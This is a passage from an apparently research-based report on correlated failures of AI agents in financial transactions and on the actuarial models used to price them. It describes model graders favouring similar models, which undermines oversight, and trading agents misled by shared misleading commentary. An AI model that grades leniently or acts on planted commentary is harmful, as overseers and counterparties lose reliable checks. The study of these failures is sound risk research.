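Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks and measured how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer. To find the rate expected by chance for each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate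 how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Shared failures still exceeded chance on average. However, their calculation of chance assumes that the questions one model gets wrong are unrelated to those the other gets wrong, so some of the excess comes from questions that are hard for all the models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which gives a better idea of how often many models reach the same decision. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random from a set of 20, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, this would have happened to 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰). Some of the difference is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly with every firm, but the result still shows that assuming independence can lead to a large underestimate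 of how often 20 decisions coincide.

Better models don't solve this problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity changes with accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be correct on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

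similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The study's measure of similarity also accounted for how confident each model was in each option. The study divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

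Models can make more similar mistakes as they improve and still fail together less often, because each model also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each fail 30% of the time, with a failure correlation of 0.3. They fail together 15.3% of the time, which is 1.7 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If improvements cut each model's failure rate to 10% but double the correlation to 0.6, they fail together only 6.4% of the time, but an estimate that assumes independence is now too low by a factor of 6.4 instead of 1.7.

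Similarity also makes models grade each other more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One version of the Chinese model Qwen judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a version of Meta's Llama, although the Llama model was more accurate. An agent that reviews payments may similarly approve mistakes it would have made itself.

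### Two agents on one task

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failures directly, on tasks much closer to real transactions. Their agents applied refund policies, calculated orders, enforced transaction limits and checked names against watchlists. Ordinary code scored the results against fixed rules, so no AI judge could introduce errors. They registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before running the main experiment.

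Each of the 18,000 missions in that experiment went through two agents, and the second received the work of the first. The first agent always used Mistral Small, from the company Mistral. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 missions, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

| Second agent | Both fail: measured | Both fail: if independent | Failure correlation | Odds ratio |
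|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.82 | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. Unlike the failure correlation, it doesn't automatically decrease when one agent fails much more often than the other. This matters here because Ministral failed 51% of missions and Gemma failed 37%.

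Two copies of Mistral Small failed together two and a half times as often as expected if their failures were independent. Both failed on 90% of the missions that at least one failed. The second copy succeeded on 8% of the missions that the first one failed, compared with 63% expected under independence. Gemma succeeded on 13% of the missions that the first copy failed, and Ministral on 3%.

Some of this overlap could arise because bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents received each mission separately and never saw each other's output. In one, both copies still failed on about 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed, so most of the overlap must come from something the agents share, such as the same weaknesses or the same difficult missions.

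The failure rates in these experiments are far higher than any payment business could accept. A side experiment with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, had more realistic rates. Grok failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent, Mistral Small, failed on all 33. If the two agents had failed independently, about two joint failures would be expected. This was again a handoff, so Grok's mistakes may have caused many of Mistral's.

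Failures were nearly independent from one mission to the next. The largest correlation between successive missions had an absolute value of 0.055, and Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated that these correlations would raise the variance of the failure count by at most 15%. The agents therefore failed together more because some missions were difficult than because some periods were bad. But the whole campaign took about four hours on one day, so it is very unlikely to have captured the sudden change that a model update can cause.

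For a large portfolio, the number of agents working on the same task matters more than how strongly any two of them are correlated. Suppose 10,000 transactions consist of 5,000 tasks, each handled by two agents, with a failure correlation of 0.92 within each pair and none between tasks. The variance of the total number of failures is then 1.92 times the binomial variance, which a modest increase in reserves could cover. If 100 agents handle each task instead, it is about 92 times the binomial variance. Few firms would send the same invoice to 100 agents, but thousands of trading agents may well read the same news.

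### Trading agents with the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in price trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Each model traded partly in response to this gap, and such trading pushes the price towards the true value. Ross and colleagues used a regression to remove that part of the trading, then measured how strongly the remainder was correlated between models.

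Correlation limits the benefit of adding more models, as it does in a large book of transactions. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Adding a second similar model and averaging the two would remove about a quarter of that variance, but averaging over any number of similar models would still leave at least 0.010, about half.

The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Average capability and a shared provider together explained 47% of the variation in correlation across pairs under one measure of capability, and 58% under another. These results are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations.

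Ross and colleagues averaged five responses from each model to every scenario, which removes much of the random variation in a single real order. Individual orders would therefore be less correlated than these averages. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to trends or analysts' views as well as errors, so its correlation can't be used as the failure correlation *r* in the variance formula.

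In a second experiment, agents traded a single asset for 100 rounds alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120, then fell to 90. Ross and colleagues ran the market separately with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a version of Gemini 2.0. In each case, the price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced random traders. The agents acted alike, which helped because they were right.

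The result reversed when all agents received the same misleading commentary. In every round, they read eight comments that claimed the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

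This experiment measures the danger of shared information more than that of a shared model. Each market contained agents based on only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. But all three models were misled when tested alone, so a mixture of them would probably have been misled too.

However, language models do not always act alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. They compared language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. The Q-learning investors all withdrew together, even when the fund's prospects were good. The language models never withdrew when prospects were good, and their decisions differed when prospects were middling. Their varied choices were harder to predict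 than those of the Q-learning investors, but less likely to cause a run on the fund.

### Does a different provider help?

A firm that worries about shared mistakes might buy its models from several companies. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. The effect was also positive in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated résumés, but it was not statistically significant. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that using different models from different companies would reduce joint failures more than using different models from the same company, but they reported that this prediction failed.

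The studies' different pools of models explain much of this disagreement. The Hugging Face leaderboard has more than 60,000 pairs of models, so even a small effect is detectable. Ross and colleagues had only three pairs from the same provider among their 21, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one replacement model from each company, so they can't separate the effect of the company from that of the model. The pool also seems to matter within Kim and colleagues' data, where the effect was three times as large on Hugging Face as on the other leaderboard, even though the measure was the same and the questions were similar.

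The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the main experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the correlation with Mistral Small's failures was higher for Gemma than for Ministral, which would suggest that using a model from a different company makes failures more likely to coincide. But the odds ratio was slightly lower for Gemma. The two measures differ mainly because Ministral failed on many missions that Mistral Small handled correctly, which lowers the correlation. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to rely on the odds ratio only after they saw the data.

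The null result for changing company is also weaker than it looks. In all three layouts, the estimated odds ratio was lower with a different company, although the difference was clear in only one. A rough pooling of the three, weighted by precision, suggests that changing company divided the odds ratio by about 1.4 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.8). Changing the model within the same company had already divided it by about 5. Provider diversity may therefore have helped a little, but using a different model helped much more.

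There is less reason to think that the type of task explains the disagreement. Kim and colleagues estimated effects of similar size for résumés and for Helm's exam questions, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers used a different measure for résumés. A proper test would give the same pairs of models both exam questions and transactions, and score both in the same way.

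Capability often affects how much models agree on wrong answers at least as much as the provider does. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy raised this agreement by about 13.5 percentage points, six times the effect of a shared company. On Hugging Face, the same increase added about 5 points, slightly less than a shared company did. If firms all buy the most capable models available, they may lose much of the benefit of using different suppliers.

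Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose models without relying on company names. They compressed pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, as a zip program would, and measured how much space was saved by compressing the two together. Texts that share more patterns save more space. After they adjusted for the characters used, the most similar pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The method identifies pairs of models that are somewhat less likely to fail together, but even the least similar pairs were not independent on average.

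All of these comparisons tested models that were working as intended. Using more than one provider has a much clearer benefit when one provider's systems break. Anthropic's routing bug could not misdirect requests meant for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's update did not change Claude. A firm that splits its transactions between two providers limits the damage from a faulty update at either one, even if both models still fall for the same misleading invoice.

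### From tests to real transactions

None of these measurements comes from a log of real transactions. Kim, Goel and their colleagues mainly used multiple-choice questions, Bhardwaj and colleagues generated their missions with a program, and Ross and colleagues simulated their market.

Tests like these give every model the same question, so they overstate the correlation between failures for customers whose agents do different jobs. They can also understate the correlation because, like the repeated runs of a single agent, they leave out faulty updates and server problems.

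Reports from live markets are only suggestive so far. Finance Magnates' *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* describes brokers who noticed apparently unconnected accounts placing trades of the same size at the same time. It attributes many of these patterns to AI agents but gives no data, and matching trades are not necessarily failures.

Large financial institutions may not yet use agents widely enough to provide better evidence. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that the financial system had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. It added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The article also cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a website where people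 bet on future events.

An insurer with many customers most needs to know how strongly failures are correlated between different customers doing different things on the same day. The closest measurement is the correlation of at most about 0.055 between successive missions, which comes from a few models working for a single afternoon. A correlation of only 0.001 would multiply the variance of the total number of failures across 10,000 daily transactions by 11, but an experiment of 6,000 missions is too small to distinguish that correlation from zero.

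## How do models with a shared failure rate or a shared shock produce clusters?

The failure correlation determines how much the daily number of failures varies, but not how bad the worst days are. To estimate that, an insurer needs a model of what the transactions have in common. Statisticians, banks and reliability engineers have each developed such a model, and all three give each day a failure rate *q* that applies to every transaction on that day. Given *q*, the transactions fail independently. Failures cluster because a high *q* makes all of the day's transactions riskier.

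On a day with rate *q*, two transactions both fail with probability *q*². Over many days, the chance that both fail is the average of *q*², which equals *p*² + Var(*q*). If we substitute this for *p*₁₂ in the definition of failure correlation, we get

*r* = Var(*q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The earlier example, with a 10% chance of a bad day, is a simple case in which the rate is either 0 or 1%. The formula gives the same correlation of 0.009. Only the mean and variance of *q* enter the formula, so two models can have the same correlation but give very different probabilities for extreme days.

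### One rate for the whole batch

The beta-binomial model draws *q* from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. The average rate is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The larger *a* + *b* is, the closer *q* stays to its average. The variance of *q* is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so the failure correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

To find the distribution of the count, we average the binomial probability over all possible values of *q*:

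P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) / B(*a*, *b*)

Here B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Hua and colleagues' simulation of the Agentic Risk Standard drew a new failure probability for every job from a Beta(1.5, 8.5) distribution. If all 5,000 jobs shared one draw instead, the correlation between any two jobs' failures would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The expected number of failures would still be 750, but the standard deviation would rise from 25 to about 539. The 99.9th percentile would rise from about 830 failures to about 3,030, or three-fifths of all the jobs.

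A shared failure rate would make a large difference to an underwriter. If each job's failure rate were drawn separately and there were no collateral, the simulated underwriter's wallet would have a standard deviation of roughly $3,700. If its roughly 2,230 covered jobs shared one draw and it set premiums for the average failure rate, uncertainty about the rate alone would contribute a standard deviation of about $27,000, nearly three times the largest profit in the simulation. The simulated underwriter could avoid much of this risk by charging more on days with a high failure rate, because it knew each job's failure probability in advance. A real underwriter would usually learn the rate from its claims.

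The size of the batch matters as much as the distribution. If the 5,000 jobs came in 50 batches of 100, each with its own draw of the failure rate, the standard deviation would be about 80. A modeller therefore has to decide which transactions share a rate, because the beta distribution doesn't specify this.

In this model, a failure is evidence that the shared rate is high. If one job fails, the chance that the next one fails rises from 15% to (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1), or about 23%. Unlike in a self-exciting process, the first failure does not cause the second.

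The beta-binomial model doesn't represent the cause of a bad day, such as a faulty update or a server problem. It includes only a failure rate that varies smoothly, so it suits gradual changes, like a shift in the difficulty of the work, better than sudden breakdowns.

### A hidden threshold

Banks use a different model, which the mathematician Oldřich Vasicek developed for loans. It extends Robert Merton's 1974 model of a single borrower, who defaults if their assets are worth too little to pay their debts. For an AI-mediated transaction, a hidden margin of safety corresponds to the borrower's assets, and the transaction fails if this margin falls below a threshold.

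In the form given by van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, the margin of transaction *i* is

*z*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *F* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ε*ᵢ

*F* represents the day's conditions, which all transactions share, with low values being bad, and *ε*ᵢ represents everything particular to one transaction. *F* and the *ε*ᵢ are all independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights give each *z*ᵢ the same distribution and make the correlation between any two margins equal to *ρ*, the latent correlation.

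Let Φ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For an overall failure rate of *p*, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is −3.09 when *p* is 0.1%. Once *F* is known, a transaction fails only if its own term *ε*ᵢ is low enough to bring the margin below the threshold. Solving for *ε*ᵢ gives the failure rate for the day:

*q*(*F*) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *F*) / √(1 − *ρ*) )

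In a large portfolio, the share of transactions that fail is almost exactly *q*(*F*), because individual good and bad luck cancels out. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) proves this from the law of large numbers, and the proof doesn't require normal distributions. The worst days are then simply those with the lowest *F*. On 99.9% of days *F* is above −3.09, so the failure rate that the firm exceeds on only one day in a thousand is

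Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ* · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *ρ*) )

For a failure rate of 0.1% and a latent correlation of 0.2, the expression in the outer brackets is (−3.09 + 0.447 × 3.09)/0.894 = −1.91. Φ(−1.91) is 2.81%, or about 281 failures in 10,000 transactions. The table compares this and other quantiles with those of independent trials.

| Share of days | Failures not exceeded: independent | Failures not exceeded: latent correlation 0.2 |
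|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 14 | 24 |
| 99% | 18 | 110 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 281 |

Both columns have an average of 10 failures a day. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the firm has fewer than 10 failures on most days, and someone who watched it for a month might well conclude that its failure rate was far below 0.1%.

A latent correlation of 0.2 between the margins of two transactions produces a correlation of only about 0.006 between their failures. Both transactions fail only if both margins fall more than three standard deviations below their mean, which is rare even when the margins are modestly correlated. Anyone who uses a correlation from one kind of model in another could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

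The quantile formula is the core of international rules on bank capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks should cover expected losses through provisions and revenue, and hold capital for the gap between expected losses and the 99.9% quantile. For the firm above, that gap would be 271 failures. The Basel quantile is for losses over a year, so a bank is meant to exceed it only once in a thousand years, while a 99.9% quantile for daily losses would be exceeded once every two to three years.

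The rules also set the latent correlation. For a corporate loan with a 0.1% chance of default, van der Burgt's version of the formula gives a correlation of 0.234, which would raise the firm's failures from 281 to about 342. Regulators chose that value for companies exposed to the same economy, and it doesn't measure how strongly AI transactions depend on each other.

Regulators also chose a single shared factor because they wanted the capital required for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the bank's other loans, and essentially only single-factor models have this property. The Basel Committee says the choice does not mean it prefers this model to others. An insurer of AI agents that used the formula would face the same limitation. It would charge a new customer the same whether all of its existing customers used that customer's AI provider or none did.

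The large-portfolio approximation is less of a concern than the assumption of a normal distribution. Van der Burgt derived a correction for finite portfolios and found in simulations that it matters only for portfolios of fewer than about 100 loans. The normal distribution makes the most extreme failures less likely to coincide than some other distributions with the same latent correlation would.

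### A shock that hits many transactions at once

Common-shock models start from the events themselves. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, trace the approach to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1967 on machines with several components. In the simplest version, each of two components can suffer a fatal shock of its own, at rates *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, and a third kind of shock destroys both, at rate *λ*₁₂. Shocks of each kind arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The probability that the first component survives to time *s* and the second to time *t* is

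exp( −*λ*₁*s* − *λ*₂*t* − *λ*₁₂ · max(*s*, *t*) )

The last term contains the later of the two times because the shared shock must not arrive before then. Suppose each of two agents has an average of 0.9 faults of its own a year, and a shared fault stops both an average of 0.1 times a year. The probability that their first fault is a shared one is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%. If they failed independently, they would almost never stop at the same moment.

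Lindskog and McNeil extend this to shocks that a component may survive, which is more realistic for AI transactions because a faulty update rarely makes every payment fail. They also show that the variance of the number of losses depends on how often a shock causes losses together. In one example, storms cause an average of 55 insured losses in France and Germany over five years. The variance is also 55 if no storm can hit both countries. It rises to 85 if some storms can hit both and cause losses in each independently, and to 95 if the two losses coincide as often as possible.

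For the firm with 10,000 transactions a day, suppose that a shock arrives on one day in 2,000, or about once in five and a half years, and makes 5% of that day's transactions fail. The expected number of failures on a shock day is 500. To keep the overall failure rate at 0.1%, the rate on ordinary days must be slightly lower, at 0.0975%. The variance of *q* is then

0.0005 × 0.9995 × (0.05 − 0.000975)² = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

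Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) gives a failure correlation of 0.0012.

When shocks are rare, the failure correlation is roughly the share of all failures that shocks cause, multiplied by the failure rate during a shock. Here shocks cause an average of 0.25 of the 10 failures a day, or 2.5%, and the failure rate during a shock is 5%, so the correlation is about 2.5% × 5% = 0.00125.

Rare, severe shocks are therefore more dangerous than frequent, mild ones that cause the same number of failures on average. If one day in 20 brought five extra failures, the firm would still average 0.25 shock failures a day, but the variance of the daily count would rise by only about 12%. The rare shock multiplies that variance by 13.

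Lindskog and McNeil found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 companies with 1,250 expected defaults a year. Without common shocks, the number of defaults exceeded 1,331 in only 1% of simulated years. When common shocks caused all the defaults, that threshold rose to 2,948. (The headings in their results table appear to be swapped, since independent defaults would give 1,331.) In other runs, where common shocks always caused 60% of defaults, making the shocks eight times as frequent and one-eighth as severe lowered the threshold from 3,898 to 1,972. They advise modellers who are unsure to err towards shocks that are too rare and too severe.

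Nuclear engineers use common-cause models because a single cause can disable a safety system and all its backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance to a reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, is unrelated to the beta distribution. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest are independent. For three components, the chance that all fail is approximately

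*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³

The three payment checks each miss 5% of errors. With a *β* of 10%, an error gets past all three about 1 time in 200, compared with 1 in 8,000 if the checks failed independently. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would reduce the independent figure to 1 in 160,000, but the figure with a *β* of 10% would stay at about 1 in 200 because the common causes would make the fourth check fail too.

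The beta-factor model works for a few redundant checks but is too crude for a large portfolio, because in the model a common cause would make all 10,000 transactions fail. Rausand and Lundteigen also list the binomial failure rate model, in which each component fails with some probability when a shock arrives. The firm's 5% shock is of this type.

Either method requires someone to decide which components belong to a group. A report by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes groups of similar components, such as those with the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also warns that analysts can overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Grouping AI agents by model name can be wrong, as it would have been for the Claude bugs of August 2025.

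Common-shock models require estimates of how often each kind of shock occurs and how severe it is, but the shocks that matter most may never have happened, so there may be no data for estimating either. The version used here also assumes that every shock is equally severe, although a real fault might affect 0.5% of transactions or 50%.

### Equal correlations, different tails

The three models can all produce the same average failure rate and the same correlation between failures. A beta-binomial with *a* = 0.83 and *b* = 830 has a failure rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.0012, like the shock example. So does the threshold model if the latent correlation is 0.074. The table compares the three models for 10,000 transactions a day.

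| | Independent | Shared shock | Beta-binomial | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Days with no failures | 0.005% | 0.006% | 12% | 5% |
| Failures not exceeded on 99.9% of days | 21 | 22 | 80 | about 99 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% of days | 22 | 261 | 92 | about 124 |
| Chance of more than 50 failures | 3.3 in 10²⁰ | 0.05% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
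| Chance of more than 400 failures | below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 0.05% | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 8 million |

The firm exceeds its reserve of 50 failures on about one day in 87 under the beta-binomial model, compared with one day in 2,000 under the shock model. But a day with more than 400 failures is more than a hundred billion times as likely under the shock model as under the beta-binomial.

Both models add about 120 to the variance of the daily failure count, but they distribute it differently. In the shock model, all of the added variance comes from the one day in 2,000 that has about 490 extra failures (490² × 0.0005 ≈ 120). On every other day, failures are distributed almost exactly as if they were independent. The beta-binomial model spreads the added variance over all days, so 12% of days have no failures and about 13% have more than 21.

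That leaves the beta-binomial with very little variance for extreme days. At high failure rates *q*, its density falls roughly in proportion to (1 − *q*)⁸³⁰, and that factor is about 2 in 10¹⁵ when *q* is 4%. The threshold model has a heavier tail, but *F* would still have to be more than five standard deviations below its mean to produce 400 failures.

Failure correlation depends only on pairs of transactions, so it doesn't capture this difference. In all three models, two given transactions both fail with probability 2.2 in a million. Three given transactions all fail with probability 63 in a billion under the shock, but only 7.5 in a billion under the beta-binomial, and the ratio between the two models' probabilities increases for larger groups.

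Which model looks more dangerous can therefore depend on the risk measure. With the shock, value at risk at the 0.1% level is 22 failures, only one more than under independence, because the shock occurs on fewer than one day in a thousand. Expected shortfall with the shock is 261 failures, the highest in the table. A firm that doubled its reserve from 50 to 100 failures would cut the chance of exceeding it from 1.2% to 0.02% under the beta-binomial model, but the chance would stay at 0.05% under the shock model.

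### The floor that pooling cannot remove

Correlation limits the benefit of pooling, and a shared rate shows where the limit comes from. The variance of the share of transactions that fail has two parts:

Var(*K*/*n*) = E[*q*(1 − *q*)]/*n* + Var(*q*)

The first part is the random variation left once *q* is known, averaged over days. It shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The second part is the variation in the rate itself, which doesn't depend on *n*, so adding transactions can't reduce it. The floor that Ross and colleagues estimated for trading models has the same form.

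In the shock example, the floor corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points around an average failure rate of 0.1%. A firm with a million transactions a day would expect 1,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 1,100. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would be 32.

Variance is a poor guide to extreme losses, as the table shows, so a floor on expected shortfall is more useful. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove one for fleets of agents that run on the same foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a developer builds an agent. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. In their model, each agent has a loss of its own, with mean *μ*, and these losses are independent. With probability *π*, a shared shock adds an average of *M* to every agent's loss. As the fleet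 grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent, taken over the worst fraction *α* of cases, approaches

*μ* + *Mπ*/*α*

The expected loss is only *μ* + *Mπ*. The result holds only if *π* is no larger than *α*, so that every shock falls within the worst cases.

The proof starts with the law of large numbers. The average of the agents' own losses converges to *μ*, so the fleet's average loss approaches *μ* without a shock and *μ* + *M* with one. Expected shortfall can change by at most 1/*α* times the average absolute change in the loss, so it converges too. Shocks make up a fraction *π*/*α* of the worst cases, and each adds *M*, which gives the formula. If the model has no shared shock, the floor is *μ* and pooling removes all of the tail risk.

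We can apply the formula to the firm's shock by treating each transaction as an agent and each failure as one unit of loss. Then *μ* is 0.000975, *M* is 0.049, *π* is 0.0005 and *α* is 0.001. The floor is 0.0255, or 255 failures per 10,000 transactions. The firm's actual figure of 261 is close to that, so handling more transactions would hardly lower the rate.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the theorem with *μ* = 0.15, *M* = 1, a 3% chance of a shock, and the worst 5% of cases. The floor is 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18, and a simulation of up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. The simulation confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. They describe all their parameters as illustrative and leave open how to calibrate them to real data.

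An earlier simulation in the same work measures the effect in dollars, as the capital needed to cover an agent's recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. One agent alone needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, much closer to the expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782. The simulation links the agents through a hidden threshold like Vasicek's, with a latent correlation of 0.55 and a 3% chance that an attack is triggered. These numbers are illustrative too.

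The floor limits the benefit of diversification for the fleet with a shared model but doesn't eliminate it, although Nagaraj and Lee say the fleet gets essentially none. By their own figures, each agent would need $2,245 if the agents' losses moved in perfect step. Pooling lowers this by about 65% for the fleet with a shared model, compared with 93% for independent agents.

They recommend depending less on any single foundation model. How much this helps depends on the risk measure. Suppose the firm splits its transactions evenly between two providers, each with its own independent shock on one day in 2,000. The variance of the shared rate halves, and a day with one shock brings about 255 failures instead of 500. But shock days become twice as common, so expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of days falls only from 261 to about 255. With more providers it would fall further, because each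 shock would be smaller and shocks would occur on more than 0.1% of days.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring cannot remove the floor. For irreversible harm, this follows from their assumption that detection comes only after the action is complete. That assumption is reasonable for a single irrevocable transfer, but a day's payments happen in sequence, and none of the models here includes their order. If a shock made 5% of payments fail from the start of the day, the firm would reach 50 failures after about 1,000 payments. If it recognised each failure immediately and stopped there, it would avoid about 450 of the 500 failures expected by the end of the day.

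## When does a model need heavy-tailed dependence?

The threshold model assumes that the hidden margins of safety follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, two margins are rarely extremely low at the same time, even if they are strongly correlated. A model needs heavier-tailed dependence if extreme conditions tend to affect many transactions together. Credit modellers learned to take this possibility seriously, but the main test on AI models points to a different cause, which is that every model fails on some of the same problems.

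### One pair of transactions

Suppose an agent makes two payments, one to a supplier and one to a hotel. Each payment has a hidden margin of safety and fails if that margin is in the lowest 0.1% of its distribution. The probability that both payments fail is the probability that both margins are in their lowest 0.1% together.

A copula *C*(*u*, *v*) gives the probability that the first margin is in its lowest fraction *u* while the second is in its lowest fraction *v*, so both payments fail with probability *C*(0.001, 0.001). If the margins are independent, *C*(*u*, *v*) = *u* × *v*, and both fail one time in a million. If the two margins always have the same rank, *C*(*u*, *v*) is the smaller of *u* and *v*, and both fail one time in a thousand.

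A copula uses only ranks, so it is the same whether we measure the margins in dollars or on some other scale. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution of continuous variables splits into the individual distributions and exactly one copula. *Modelling Dependent Defaults* (Frey and McNeil, 2001) shows that in threshold models, the individual failure probabilities and the copula of the margins together determine the whole distribution of the number of failures.

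The threshold model of the previous section uses the Gaussian copula, which is the copula of a joint normal distribution. Other copulas can have the same correlation but differ in how often extreme values coincide. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) drew 5,000 pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which makes very high values coincide more often. In both sets, each value was normally distributed and the correlation was about 0.7. Both values were above 2 in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and above 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

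### Tail dependence

Tail dependence measures what happens to a pair as the threshold becomes more extreme. For low values, it is the limit

*λ* = lim *C*(*u*, *u*)/*u* as *u* approaches 0

If each payment fails with probability *u*, the ratio *C*(*u*, *u*)/*u* is the chance that the second fails given that the first does. The table shows this chance for three copulas. The Student t copula here has 4 degrees of freedom, which control how heavy its tails are.

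| Failure rate of each payment | Independent | Gaussian, latent correlation 0.5 | Student t, latent correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.3% | 25.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.45% | 25.3% |

The Gaussian column falls to zero and the t column levels off. If the first margin is *x* standard deviations below its mean, then under a Gaussian copula with latent correlation *ρ*, the second is expected to be *ρx* below its mean. It must drop by another (1 − *ρ*)*x* to be as low as the first. Given the first margin, the second has a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²), however low the first is, so the extra drop is *x*√((1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)) conditional standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2.7 at 1 in a million. It grows without limit as *x* does,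 so *λ* is zero for every correlation below 1.

The t copula starts from the same normal margins but multiplies all of them by one random scale, √(*ν*/*W*). Here *ν* is the number of degrees of freedom and *W* is a chi-squared variable with *ν* degrees of freedom. When *W* happens to be close to zero, the scale is large and every margin becomes volatile at once. An extremely low first margin is then usually a sign of a large scale, and the second margin's spread grows in proportion to *x*. The extra drop of (1 − *ρ*)*x* stays at a fixed number of spreads, so its probability doesn't vanish. The limit is

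*λ* = 2 · *t*ᵥ₊₁( −√((*ν* + 1)(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)) )

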